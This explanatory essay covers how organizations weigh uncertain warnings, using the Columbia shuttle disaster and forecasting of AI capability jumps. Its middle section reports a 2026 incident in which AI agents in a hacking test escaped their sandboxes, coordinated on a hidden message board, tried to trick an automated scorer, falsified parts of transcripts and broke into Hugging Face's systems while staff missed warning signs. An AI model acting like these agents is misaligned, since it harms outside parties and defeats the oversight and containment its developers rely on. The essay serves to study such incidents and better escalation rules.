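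A summary can weaken a warning in one step by leaving out the uncertainty. If "probably harmless, but we can't rule out a disaster" is shortened to "probably harmless", the statement is still true but no longer gives anyone a reason to investigate.

### Columbia

NASA's emails, logs and meeting transcripts from January 2003 record one warning almost hour by hour. About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam 21 to 27 inches long (NASA, 2013) broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour. On 1 February, hot air entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

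According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, film analysts spotted the strike on 17 January. They had never seen such a large piece hit so late in the ascent, and no camera had a clear view of the damage, so they asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. That afternoon, before any analysis had started, shuttle managers recorded their belief that the strike posed no safety issue.

Engineers initially classified the strike as "out-of-family", meaning outside previous experience. NASA's procedures then required the group analyzing it to become a "Tiger Team", with defined responsibilities and a place in the chain of command. Instead, it became a Debris Assessment Team, and no shuttle manager took charge of it.

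By 21 January, NASA and contractor staff had made three separate requests for images. One manager called the Defense Department that day about the second request, and another called on the morning of 22 January about the first. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they said no. She never asked the team analyzing the strike, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of the 22 January call.

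A contractor's manager told the engineers that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". The engineers wanted the images to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but to establish such a need they first had to show that it was. When a tile expert asked why they wanted pictures, they answered that something the size of a large cooler had hit the shuttle at 500 miles an hour, and he pressed them for more reasons. They had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that it was safe.

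Ham's other reason for dropping the request was that nothing could be done about any damage. If that had been true, the escalation threshold would have been 100%, because escalating is not worthwhile if it prevents no harm. But NASA studied the options only after the accident, when it concluded that if managers had confirmed catastrophic damage before 22 January, they might have launched the shuttle Atlantis in time to rescue the crew. The board called this plan challenging but feasible. The requests of 21 January came almost too late for it, so the one on 17 January mattered most.

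The uncertainty disappeared in stages. The engineers' computer model, Crater, predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the thickness of a heat-protection tile. Crater was known to overstate the damage from small debris, so the engineers assumed that it had done so here too, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces used to test the model. They concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. At 7 a.m. on 24 January, they presented this result and stressed how uncertain it was.

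An hour later, the manager who had heard the briefing summarized it for Ham's team without the engineers' charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham restated the result as meaning that there was no safety issue and only repairs would be needed after landing. The official minutes contained nothing about the strike.

Some people who were worried also held back. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, drafted an email calling the refusal to seek images "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. An engineer at another NASA center simulated landings with two flat tires. He sent his favorable results to a wide group but his worst ones only to his managers and a few engineers.

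Both the engineers and the managers underestimated the danger. On 27 January, the engineers agreed that the strike posed no danger to the flight, but their analysis had concentrated on the tiles instead of the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, where the foam hit. Foam had also struck earlier shuttles without disaster, so both groups had become used to it, a process called the normalization of deviance. The engineers were better at recognizing how little they knew, but they failed to get that across to the people who could order the pictures.

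*Facing ambiguous threats* (Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2006) uses Columbia as its main example of an organization responding badly to a sign that might mean catastrophe. It recommends a short period of intense inquiry whenever such a sign appears, in which people can ask uncomfortable questions without fear of retribution if the threat proves harmless. Under that approach, the engineers' uncertainty would have been a reason to take the pictures.

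### Why a low rating is easier to give

NASA's managers also had a practical reason to prefer a mild classification. In October 2002, an earlier shuttle flight lost foam from the same part of the tank. For the first time in the program's history, managers classified this type of loss as an "action" instead of the more serious "In-Flight Anomaly", and the next shuttle flew with the problem unsolved.

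NASA's rules required it to resolve serious problems before the next flight, so a severe rating for Columbia's foam strike would have delayed a launch planned for about a month later. That delay would have threatened the deadline of 19 February 2004 for a major part of the International Space Station. NASA headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. Ham was also helping to run the next launch. On 21 January, she wrote that the earlier argument for flying despite the foam loss was "lousy", but she was mostly concerned about the next flight. The evidence supports no more than the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's conclusion that the deadline may have subtly influenced how managers handled both foam strikes.

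Many severity scales create a similar incentive. A high rating can mean waking people, stopping work, notifying a regulator and explaining who was at fault, while a low one usually leads to no action or further review.

A needless call or a missed leak can therefore harm the duty officer and the plant to different degrees. Suppose a needless call does the officer 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and a missed leak does 20 through blame, while the missed leak does the plant 500. The officer's threshold for calling is then a 1/21 chance of a serious leak, or about 4.8%, compared with 0.2% for the plant. An officer who correctly puts the chance at 1% will rate the alarm as minor and not call the manager. This will look like an error of judgment to anyone who reads the log later, although the officer's estimate was right.

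If supervisors review only the high ratings, they will correct the exaggerated ones and leave the ones that are too low. The logged ratings will then understate severity on average, even if officers err equally often in both directions.

### What false alarms cost

Managers can reasonably object to making escalation easier because people stop listening to someone who raises too many false alarms. Researchers tested this with data on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

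Before that analysis, researchers had found little evidence that false alarms weaken responses. A later survey supported the effect. A county's actual false alarm rate predicted how people responded to warnings, but not what they believed the rate to be. People also disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm. If residents don't know the rate, they are probably not losing trust by counting false alarms, and some other difference between counties may explain part of the result. Both findings are compatible with Mileti and Peek's view that officials can limit the damage by explaining a false alarm.

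The earlier example of 1,000 anomalies, ten of them serious, gives an idea of how large the effect would have to be. Escalating everything cost 990, compared with 5,000 for escalating nothing. If the false alarms led managers to ignore a fraction f of the real warnings, the cost of escalating everything would rise to

990 + 5,000 × f

This stays below 5,000 until managers ignore about 80% of the real warnings. The tornado results suggest a much smaller effect, but tornado warnings are wrong far less often than 99 times in 100. After the officer had woken a manager for nothing on 99 nights, the manager might well stop answering the phone.

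### Keeping warnings intact

Shortening a warning's route makes it more likely to reach the top. If each of four levels has an 80% chance of passing a warning on, it reaches the top 41% of the time. Using only one such step would raise that to 80%. Two separate four-level routes would raise it to 65%, but only if they fail independently. The requests for images of Columbia took three routes, but these were not independent, because Ham's decision ended all of them.

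Organizations can also give someone the job of objecting. NASA had safety representatives at the meetings about Columbia, but the board found that they accepted the analysis instead of questioning it. The agency's highest-ranking safety official deferred to the shuttle managers when asked about images. Columbia is only one case, but it shows that people assigned to object need to be independent and in the habit of using that independence.

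A smaller first response to a warning makes false alarms less disruptive. Roberto and colleagues describe hospitals that give nurses a list of early signs of cardiac arrest. A nurse who sees one can call a small team to assess the patient without first proving that anything is wrong. Some of these hospitals reported far fewer cardiac arrests. However, MERIT (2005), a randomized trial in 23 Australian hospitals, found that such teams received many more calls but did not clearly reduce cardiac arrests or unexpected deaths. Making it easier to raise a concern seems to produce more warnings, but better outcomes also depend on what the team can do when it arrives.

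The evidence for changing an organization's culture is weaker. Georgia Tech reports Park's advice to build a "preoccupation with failure", in which employees learn to mention possible problems even when they are unsure. Her research tested why people miss problems or stay silent, so it supports her explanation of the problem more than her advice. AONL's *Cultures of silence among health professionals harm patients, study finds* describes a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators, in which 32% said they speak up about colleagues' potentially harmful actions, up from 10% in 2005. Those who spoke up reported better results for patients, but speaking up may also be easier in hospitals that are already well run.

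Another approach is to collect the evidence automatically. The board recommended that NASA obtain images of every shuttle in orbit as a standard requirement. Engineers would then no longer need to prove a "mandatory need" or go over a manager's head to get them. BTW Media reports that an independent group judged NASA to have met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. On that flight, a large piece of foam broke off another part of the tank, and this time NASA paused the program and redesigned the part. However, managers who had just lost a crew might have done the same under the old rules.

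## How OpenAI judged the Hugging Face incident as it unfolded

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and were supposed to be working in sandboxes, closed environments that cut them off from the internet and from one another. The break-in was an anomalous AI incident, one in which an AI system does something its developers neither intended nor expected and whose seriousness is unclear at first. OpenAI's staff had been seeing related signs since late May and had to judge how serious each one was.

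Published accounts include very little of the OpenAI staff's reasoning. Nearly everything the public knows about their decisions comes from a technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contained essentially no reasoning from employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day, but it had agreed with OpenAI to examine what the agents did, not how the company responded. Any explanation of the staff's judgments is therefore an inference from what they saw and did.

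| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the test run |
| 5–7 July | An outage, then signs that agents had taken over an internal service | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
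| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–21 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Stopped the test, found the link to Hugging Face and announced it |

The accounts differ on some details. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied the technical report, lists the rebuilding of the service under 8 July, while the technical report says the service was back online early on 6 July. The opening summary of Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. That merges two events, because OpenAI did not decide to let the test continue until a month later.

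### The signs in late May

On 12 May, an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board and noticed that agents had broken the rules by reaching the internet. OpenAI does not say which team noticed this, how serious the team thought it was, or whom the team told.

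Normalization of deviance may explain why no strong response followed, since agents cheat on tests often enough for it to look ordinary. LawAI, which studies AI and the law, quotes an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". OpenAI writes that the vast majority of the cheating it sees involves finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. A team used to such cases could easily have taken the message board for another routine case of cheating.

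The same facts also support a more charitable explanation, that a low estimate was a reasonable starting point if thousands of earlier shortcuts had done no harm. Choosing between the two explanations requires knowing whether staff had investigated how far agents could get in those earlier cases or had only noticed that no harm followed.

Even with a low estimate, telling nobody would have been hard to justify. A barrier meant to keep agents off the internet had failed, and messaging the security staff takes very little effort. If an escape that does serious harm is 10,000 times as bad as a needless message, a message is worth sending once the probability of such an escape exceeds about 0.01%. The team may well have sent one, in which case the failure lay with whoever received it.

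### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were also using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required.

During a hacking test, responders can easily attribute any alert to the test, because the agents are supposed to hack. That explains the scanning well, but not why agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a responder starts with a 2% chance that the test is out of control. If scanning occurs in 50% of tests that are under control and 90% of those that are not, seeing it raises the estimate to only 3.5% (a likelihood ratio of 1.8). If a message board appears in 2% of tests under control and 40%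 of the others, seeing that as well raises the estimate to 42% (a ratio of 20). A responder who attributes both signs to the hacking test would not go above 3.5%.

The staff may instead have judged the risk correctly but doubted that they could act on it. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end a test, which suggests that this was unclear in June. The phrase "not required" also resembles the "mandatory need" that NASA's engineers had to show before anyone would photograph Columbia's wing. If the staff were asking whether they had to stop the test, they could have answered no and still thought the test was risky. But the phrase comes from OpenAI's later summary, so the staff may not have put the question that way.

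They also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before. OpenAI does not describe anyone finding evidence of this until 5 July.

### The outage and the repair

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made the package service unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorized account and other signs that agents had gained administrator-level control. This time they rated the problem serious. OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The company resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again.

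The staff responded as they would to a serious flaw in one piece of software, closing the known security holes and telling the company that makes it. That would have been enough if the danger had come only from those holes. But if agents in separate tests were cooperating to get around restrictions, someone should have expected them to look for another way. OpenAI writes that it did not yet understand what the message board meant for containing the agents or for alignment (whether AI systems behave as their developers intend).

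Much of this could have happened because the right people lacked the facts, even if no one had clung to a frame. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication. But one team had seen the board in May, and responders had seen it on 27 June. Like the operator, the guard and the driver at the chemical plant, each group had only part of the evidence. This is the best-supported explanation in the case, because OpenAI's own account identifies who lacked the information.

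The repair may also have looked more successful than it was. The technical report's chronology lists three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, all of which failed. It does not record whether anyone found these failures reassuring. They were weak evidence that the repair had worked, because even if each attempt had a 63% chance of succeeding, all three would fail about 5% of the time. They also provided no evidence about routes that the agents had not yet tried.

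### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

OpenAI's report mentions no alert or staff decision about the main attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running on these tests, so the lack of alerts was very little evidence that they were safe. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitoring spots this type of behavior.

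Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's staff seem to have thought the company might be a victim of the attack, but not that it might be the source.

This was reasonable for an employee who knew only about the announcement, since many people might attack a company like Hugging Face, but much less so for someone who knew about all the earlier signs. Hugging Face had described "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to another Fortune article (2026), and OpenAI had found its own agents in control of an internal service less than two weeks before. The published record does not show whether anyone at OpenAI had both facts in mind on 17 July.

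On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to agents that were now breaking into its own network. At first, staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day. Staff accepted a very unwelcome conclusion about a day after finding the decisive evidence, so this part of the case gives little support to conservatism.

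### How the known scale grew

OpenAI treated the break-in as severe in its first public assessment on 21 July, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). It later revised mainly its account of what type of event this was. In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had "initially understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue" because the agents had compromised another company's platform. It now attributed the intrusion to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The change was not a complete reversal, since the July post had already mentioned a need for stronger alignment.

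The July post gave no count of the agents involved. In August, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) measured the event by about 17,600 recovered agent actions. METR then reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These figures measure different things, so they are not successive upward revisions. METR's count showed that hundreds of agents had worked together, which the action total could not show because a single agent could carry out 17,600 actions.

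An accurate early count of the agents involved would also have understated the incident's eventual size. Just over 50 agents had found the new message board a few hours after it appeared on 8 July, and many more joined as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Someone who knew about the board and the testing schedule could have predicted much of that growth.

OpenAI's July post described models trying to steal test solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks they could not solve.

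The investigators' own view changed as they received more data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, first visited OpenAI from 29 to 31 July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and in their second, they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August and again on 15 August, and they substantially revised their report after each visit. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a joint project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually for an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

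By then METR's investigators had spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The on-call staff on 27 June had far less information, so it is not surprising that they didn't see the whole pattern. But they needed much less information to decide whether to pause the test than METR needed to explain what had happened.

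OpenAI's first count of other incidents was also low. On 28 July, it reported a "small number" of other cases in which models had used exposed credentials, and said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face incident. In September it confirmed its role in an incident in which agents had filled a German wiki, and then disclosed six more cases. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, lists further discoveries from later that month, including the breach of an Australian government website and a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had said its review was continuing, and an unfinished search could be expected to produce a low count. Its judgment that the Hugging Face incident was the most severe still held in late September.

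The dates of these disclosures do not show when OpenAI first recognized each problem. According to Gizmodo, two anonymous people told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the German wiki for weeks. OpenAI denied a separate claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

### What staff could have known

OpenAI judged its own response in two slightly different ways on 26 August. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the OpenAI blog post says they "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI conceded that it had made a mistake, not only that an earlier response was possible.

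Neither statement shows how serious the signals looked at the time, and anyone reading about the June alert now is prone to hindsight bias. A fair assessment would also have to count the false alarms. If OpenAI's responders had investigated 500 alerts from hacking tests and the other 499 were harmless, their advice would look much better than if the June alert was the only one to involve a message board.

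Part of the criticism does not depend on hindsight. Staff knew in May that agents had reached the internet, and in June that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. OpenAI had designed the sandboxes to prevent both.

### Ordinary security failure or pressure to release

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that many security specialists think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. If so, the staff's estimates mattered less than the weak barriers around the agents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the cause was "a combination" of missing controls and models that had improved faster than expected. The July repair supports Chen's explanation, since staff closed the known holes and capable agents found a new one within two days.

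Release deadlines are another possible explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reprints part of a New York Times story of 29 September. Months before the incident, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes another passage in which the employees say no extra security measures followed.

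In reply, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but recognizes that it must improve faster. His reply appears in a Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

The emails are strong evidence that executives heard a general warning about monitoring, but weaker evidence about the decision of 27 June, because nothing published shows that the on-call staff were thinking about a release. OpenAI says it never intended to release the model that drove most of the attack, although another model in the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. If a deadline did influence the staff, it may have made them more reluctant to stop a test but not lowered their estimate of the danger.

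### One-off or warning

According to Mills, some people at OpenAI see the Hugging Face incident as a one-off. They expect later incidents to be less severe because controls have improved and the test involved an unreleased model under unusual conditions. The technical report likewise describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

It is plausible that the incident was a one-off in its severity, since months of searching had not found another as severe, but much less plausible that the behavior was a one-off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, two other AI developers, have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's own agents had built message boards and reached the internet before and after the July repair.

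OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models could now pose a risk of real loss of control. Experts cited in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) called it a wake-up call. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications.

METR's evidence supports taking the incident as a warning about how agents behave in groups. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, although their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, so concluding that they would have goes beyond what the investigation tested.

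### Why AI incidents are hard to rate

Mills reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something problematic. The incidents ranged widely in severity and included failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most had no known effect on the outside world. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even rare misbehavior produces many cases.

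Suppose reviewers have 20,000 cases, of which 20 are serious. Spending half an hour on each would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. An automated filter that catches 90% of the serious cases and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would select 18 serious cases and 999 harmless ones. A flagged case would have a 1.8% chance of being serious, and an unflagged one about 0.01%. At the duty officer's threshold of 0.2%, reviewers should examine every flagged case and could leave the rest unexamined.

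Even when the filter works exactly as intended, there is about a 41% chance that the first 50 flagged cases a reviewer opens will all be harmless. A reviewer who relaxes after such a run is making the same mistake NASA made with the shuttle's safe flights.

Many tests also make misbehavior more likely, and some of the incidents under review come from exercises in which companies deliberately try to make models misbehave. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but these were experiments in which escaping was the only way to complete the task. ExploitGym unintentionally created similar conditions. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also switched off its usual safeguards. When it later added the instructions that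 ChatGPT normally runs with, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in at least one case by a factor of more than 100.

The artificial test conditions give good reason to doubt that a model would behave the same way for a customer, but they don't make the harm less serious, because Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. A reviewer who logs the incident as a "test artifact" may explain the model's behavior correctly and still underrate the harm.

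A scale based on harm already done would have missed all the early signs, scoring the message board and the forbidden internet access at zero in May and again in June. Such a scale also counts only the harm that people have found. OpenAI later discovered that agents had already used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face's platform on 26 May, though it has no evidence that this led to the July attack.

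The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels news about AI as an incident if harm has occurred or a hazard if it plausibly could. The labels do not represent the OECD's official views. One entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), concerns a reorganization, and the explanation for its label refers to what OpenAI's systems might be capable of. A category for plausible harm can capture early signs, but it also covers much of what happens at a leading AI company, so the on-call staff could not have decided from the label alone whether to stop the test.

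Many of the same events also fall outside legal reporting rules. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the European Union's AI Act probably does not require the break-in to be reported, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the German wiki incident fits neither category well. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events either. Regulators who rely on such reports will mainly learn about cases that have already gone badly wrong.

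### New rules for escalation and disclosure

OpenAI plans to base escalation on what models do rather than on the harm they have caused. Its proposed triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. The events of late May would have met the first two, but this is a weak test because OpenAI chose the triggers after learning what had happened. A better test would apply the triggers to the tens of thousands of cases under review and count how many harmless ones they escalate.

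A rule about the burden of proof is more promising. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so a one-hour response would have left time to intervene. The rule would also have reversed the default of 27 June if someone had classed that alert as one of the most severe. Staff who dislike interruptions could still avoid a pause by classing an alert as less severe.

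The disclosure procedure that OpenAI announced on 16 September works more slowly. Fried and Sabin explain that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The company will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which generally involve complex cases and other organizations, will take longer. If reviewers decide against disclosure, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leaders.

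The procedure favors disclosure even when an incident's importance is uncertain, so employees do not have to prove that a strange event is dangerous. If the procedure had existed in May and someone had flagged the message board as needing a minor investigation, OpenAI would have published the case by mid-June, about two weeks before the June alert. The security leaders would then probably have known about the board when they repaired the package service in July.

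The procedure is weakest on cases that affect other organizations, which are often the most important to outsiders. Those cases usually go on the track with no fixed deadline, although OpenAI may publish an early notice. Reviewers who want more time therefore have a reason to call a case complex. The procedure is also voluntary, and appeals go to the company's own leaders. The two employees in the New York Times story say those leaders ignored them.

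Employees also have to feel safe using it. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. The three denied leaking concerns to the press and wrote that such abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an employee who thinks raising a concern could get them fired will wait for stronger evidence before flagging a case.

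## Judging a sudden jump in AI capability

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff had alerts and failed barriers as evidence. A capability jump, a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly faster than the earlier trend, may produce neither. The only early sign may be a test score above the trend in earlier scores, when no harm has occurred. The people judging that score also expect progress. New models set records every few months, so a record alone is weak evidence of a jump, and the people judging it have to work out whether records are coming faster than before.

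### Adding up surprising results

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that AI progress has sped up at 5%. A new model then scores well above trend. If 40% of new models would score that high after a speed-up and 10% would without one, the score has a likelihood ratio of 4. Like the positive X-ray in the cancer case, it raises the probability from 5% to 17%. A second such model raises it to 46%, and a third to 77%.

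"It's probably a fluke" is therefore a correct judgment after the first result. The mistake is to keep making it. An analyst who dismisses each surprise and returns to 5% before the next one never gets above 17%:

| Surprising models so far | Analyst who adds them up | Analyst who starts again each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 46% | 17% |
| 3 | 77% | 17% |

The calculation also has to include the models with ordinary scores. Each ordinary score has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. If the three surprising models came from a group of ten and the other seven were ordinary, the probability of a speed-up is only 16%. Companies publicize their best scores, so an analyst who reads only the announcements could estimate 77% when all ten scores support only 16%. Three tests of the same model also provide little more evidence than one, because the results all reflect that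 model's strengths.

METR's first estimate of the pace of AI progress was too low. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time. The online post *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months. METR noted that the pace might have risen in 2024, but only six data points supported this. Later models confirmed the faster pace, with the horizon doubling about every three and a half months. The first estimate was reasonable, and recording the faster alternative made it easier to recognize later. Over two years, the old rate implies about 11-fold growth and the new rate about 100-fold, so anyone who kept the old rate would soon have been far off.

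### What the measures showed in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, which was above the earlier trend and five points above the previous high. A five-point gain takes about four months at the usual rate. By itself, the record is one surprising result, like the first model in the analyst's calculation.

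The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index looks more dramatic. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026.

A percentage can jump like this while the underlying ability grows steadily. In 13 months, the odds that an agent's work was good enough rose about 27-fold, from 1:39 to about 0.7:1. If the odds had grown by the same factor every month, the score would have reached about 12% halfway through and gained another 29 points in the second half, climbing three times as fast as in the first. The two scores alone can't show whether growth was steady or accelerating.

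The sharpest break appears in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast.

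The Epoch index and METR's own measure do not show the same break, according to a METR note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use multiple tokens, the pieces of text they produce one after another. If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next piece of code without improving as much on a long task. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) makes the related point that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write software.

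The break may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, without insisting that it is true.

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a similar explanation for a speed-up at Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length. Anthropic's scores did the same a year later. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's speed-up may be a later instance of the same change rather than a new one.

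The two explanations are plausible and testable. A company that has caught up should return to a steady pace, while one whose AI is speeding up its own research should keep accelerating. But catch-up is not a reason to forecast slow progress. If some leading company makes a one-off leap every year, next year's forecast should include one.

### Forecasts from 2022

Forecasters' records give a better test of bias than any single surprise. In 2022, a tournament collected predictions from 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have since had answers. On four AI questions, the forecasters had given these probabilities to what happened:

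| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes are not independent, because a single error about the pace of AI would throw off all four forecasts. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they were completely dependent, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The record is good evidence that both groups underestimated AI, but it is closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

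The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not generally underestimate new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

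Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that just extended current trends, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly. This also counts against the simple explanation that forecasters stay too close to the trend.

### The revisions of November 2026

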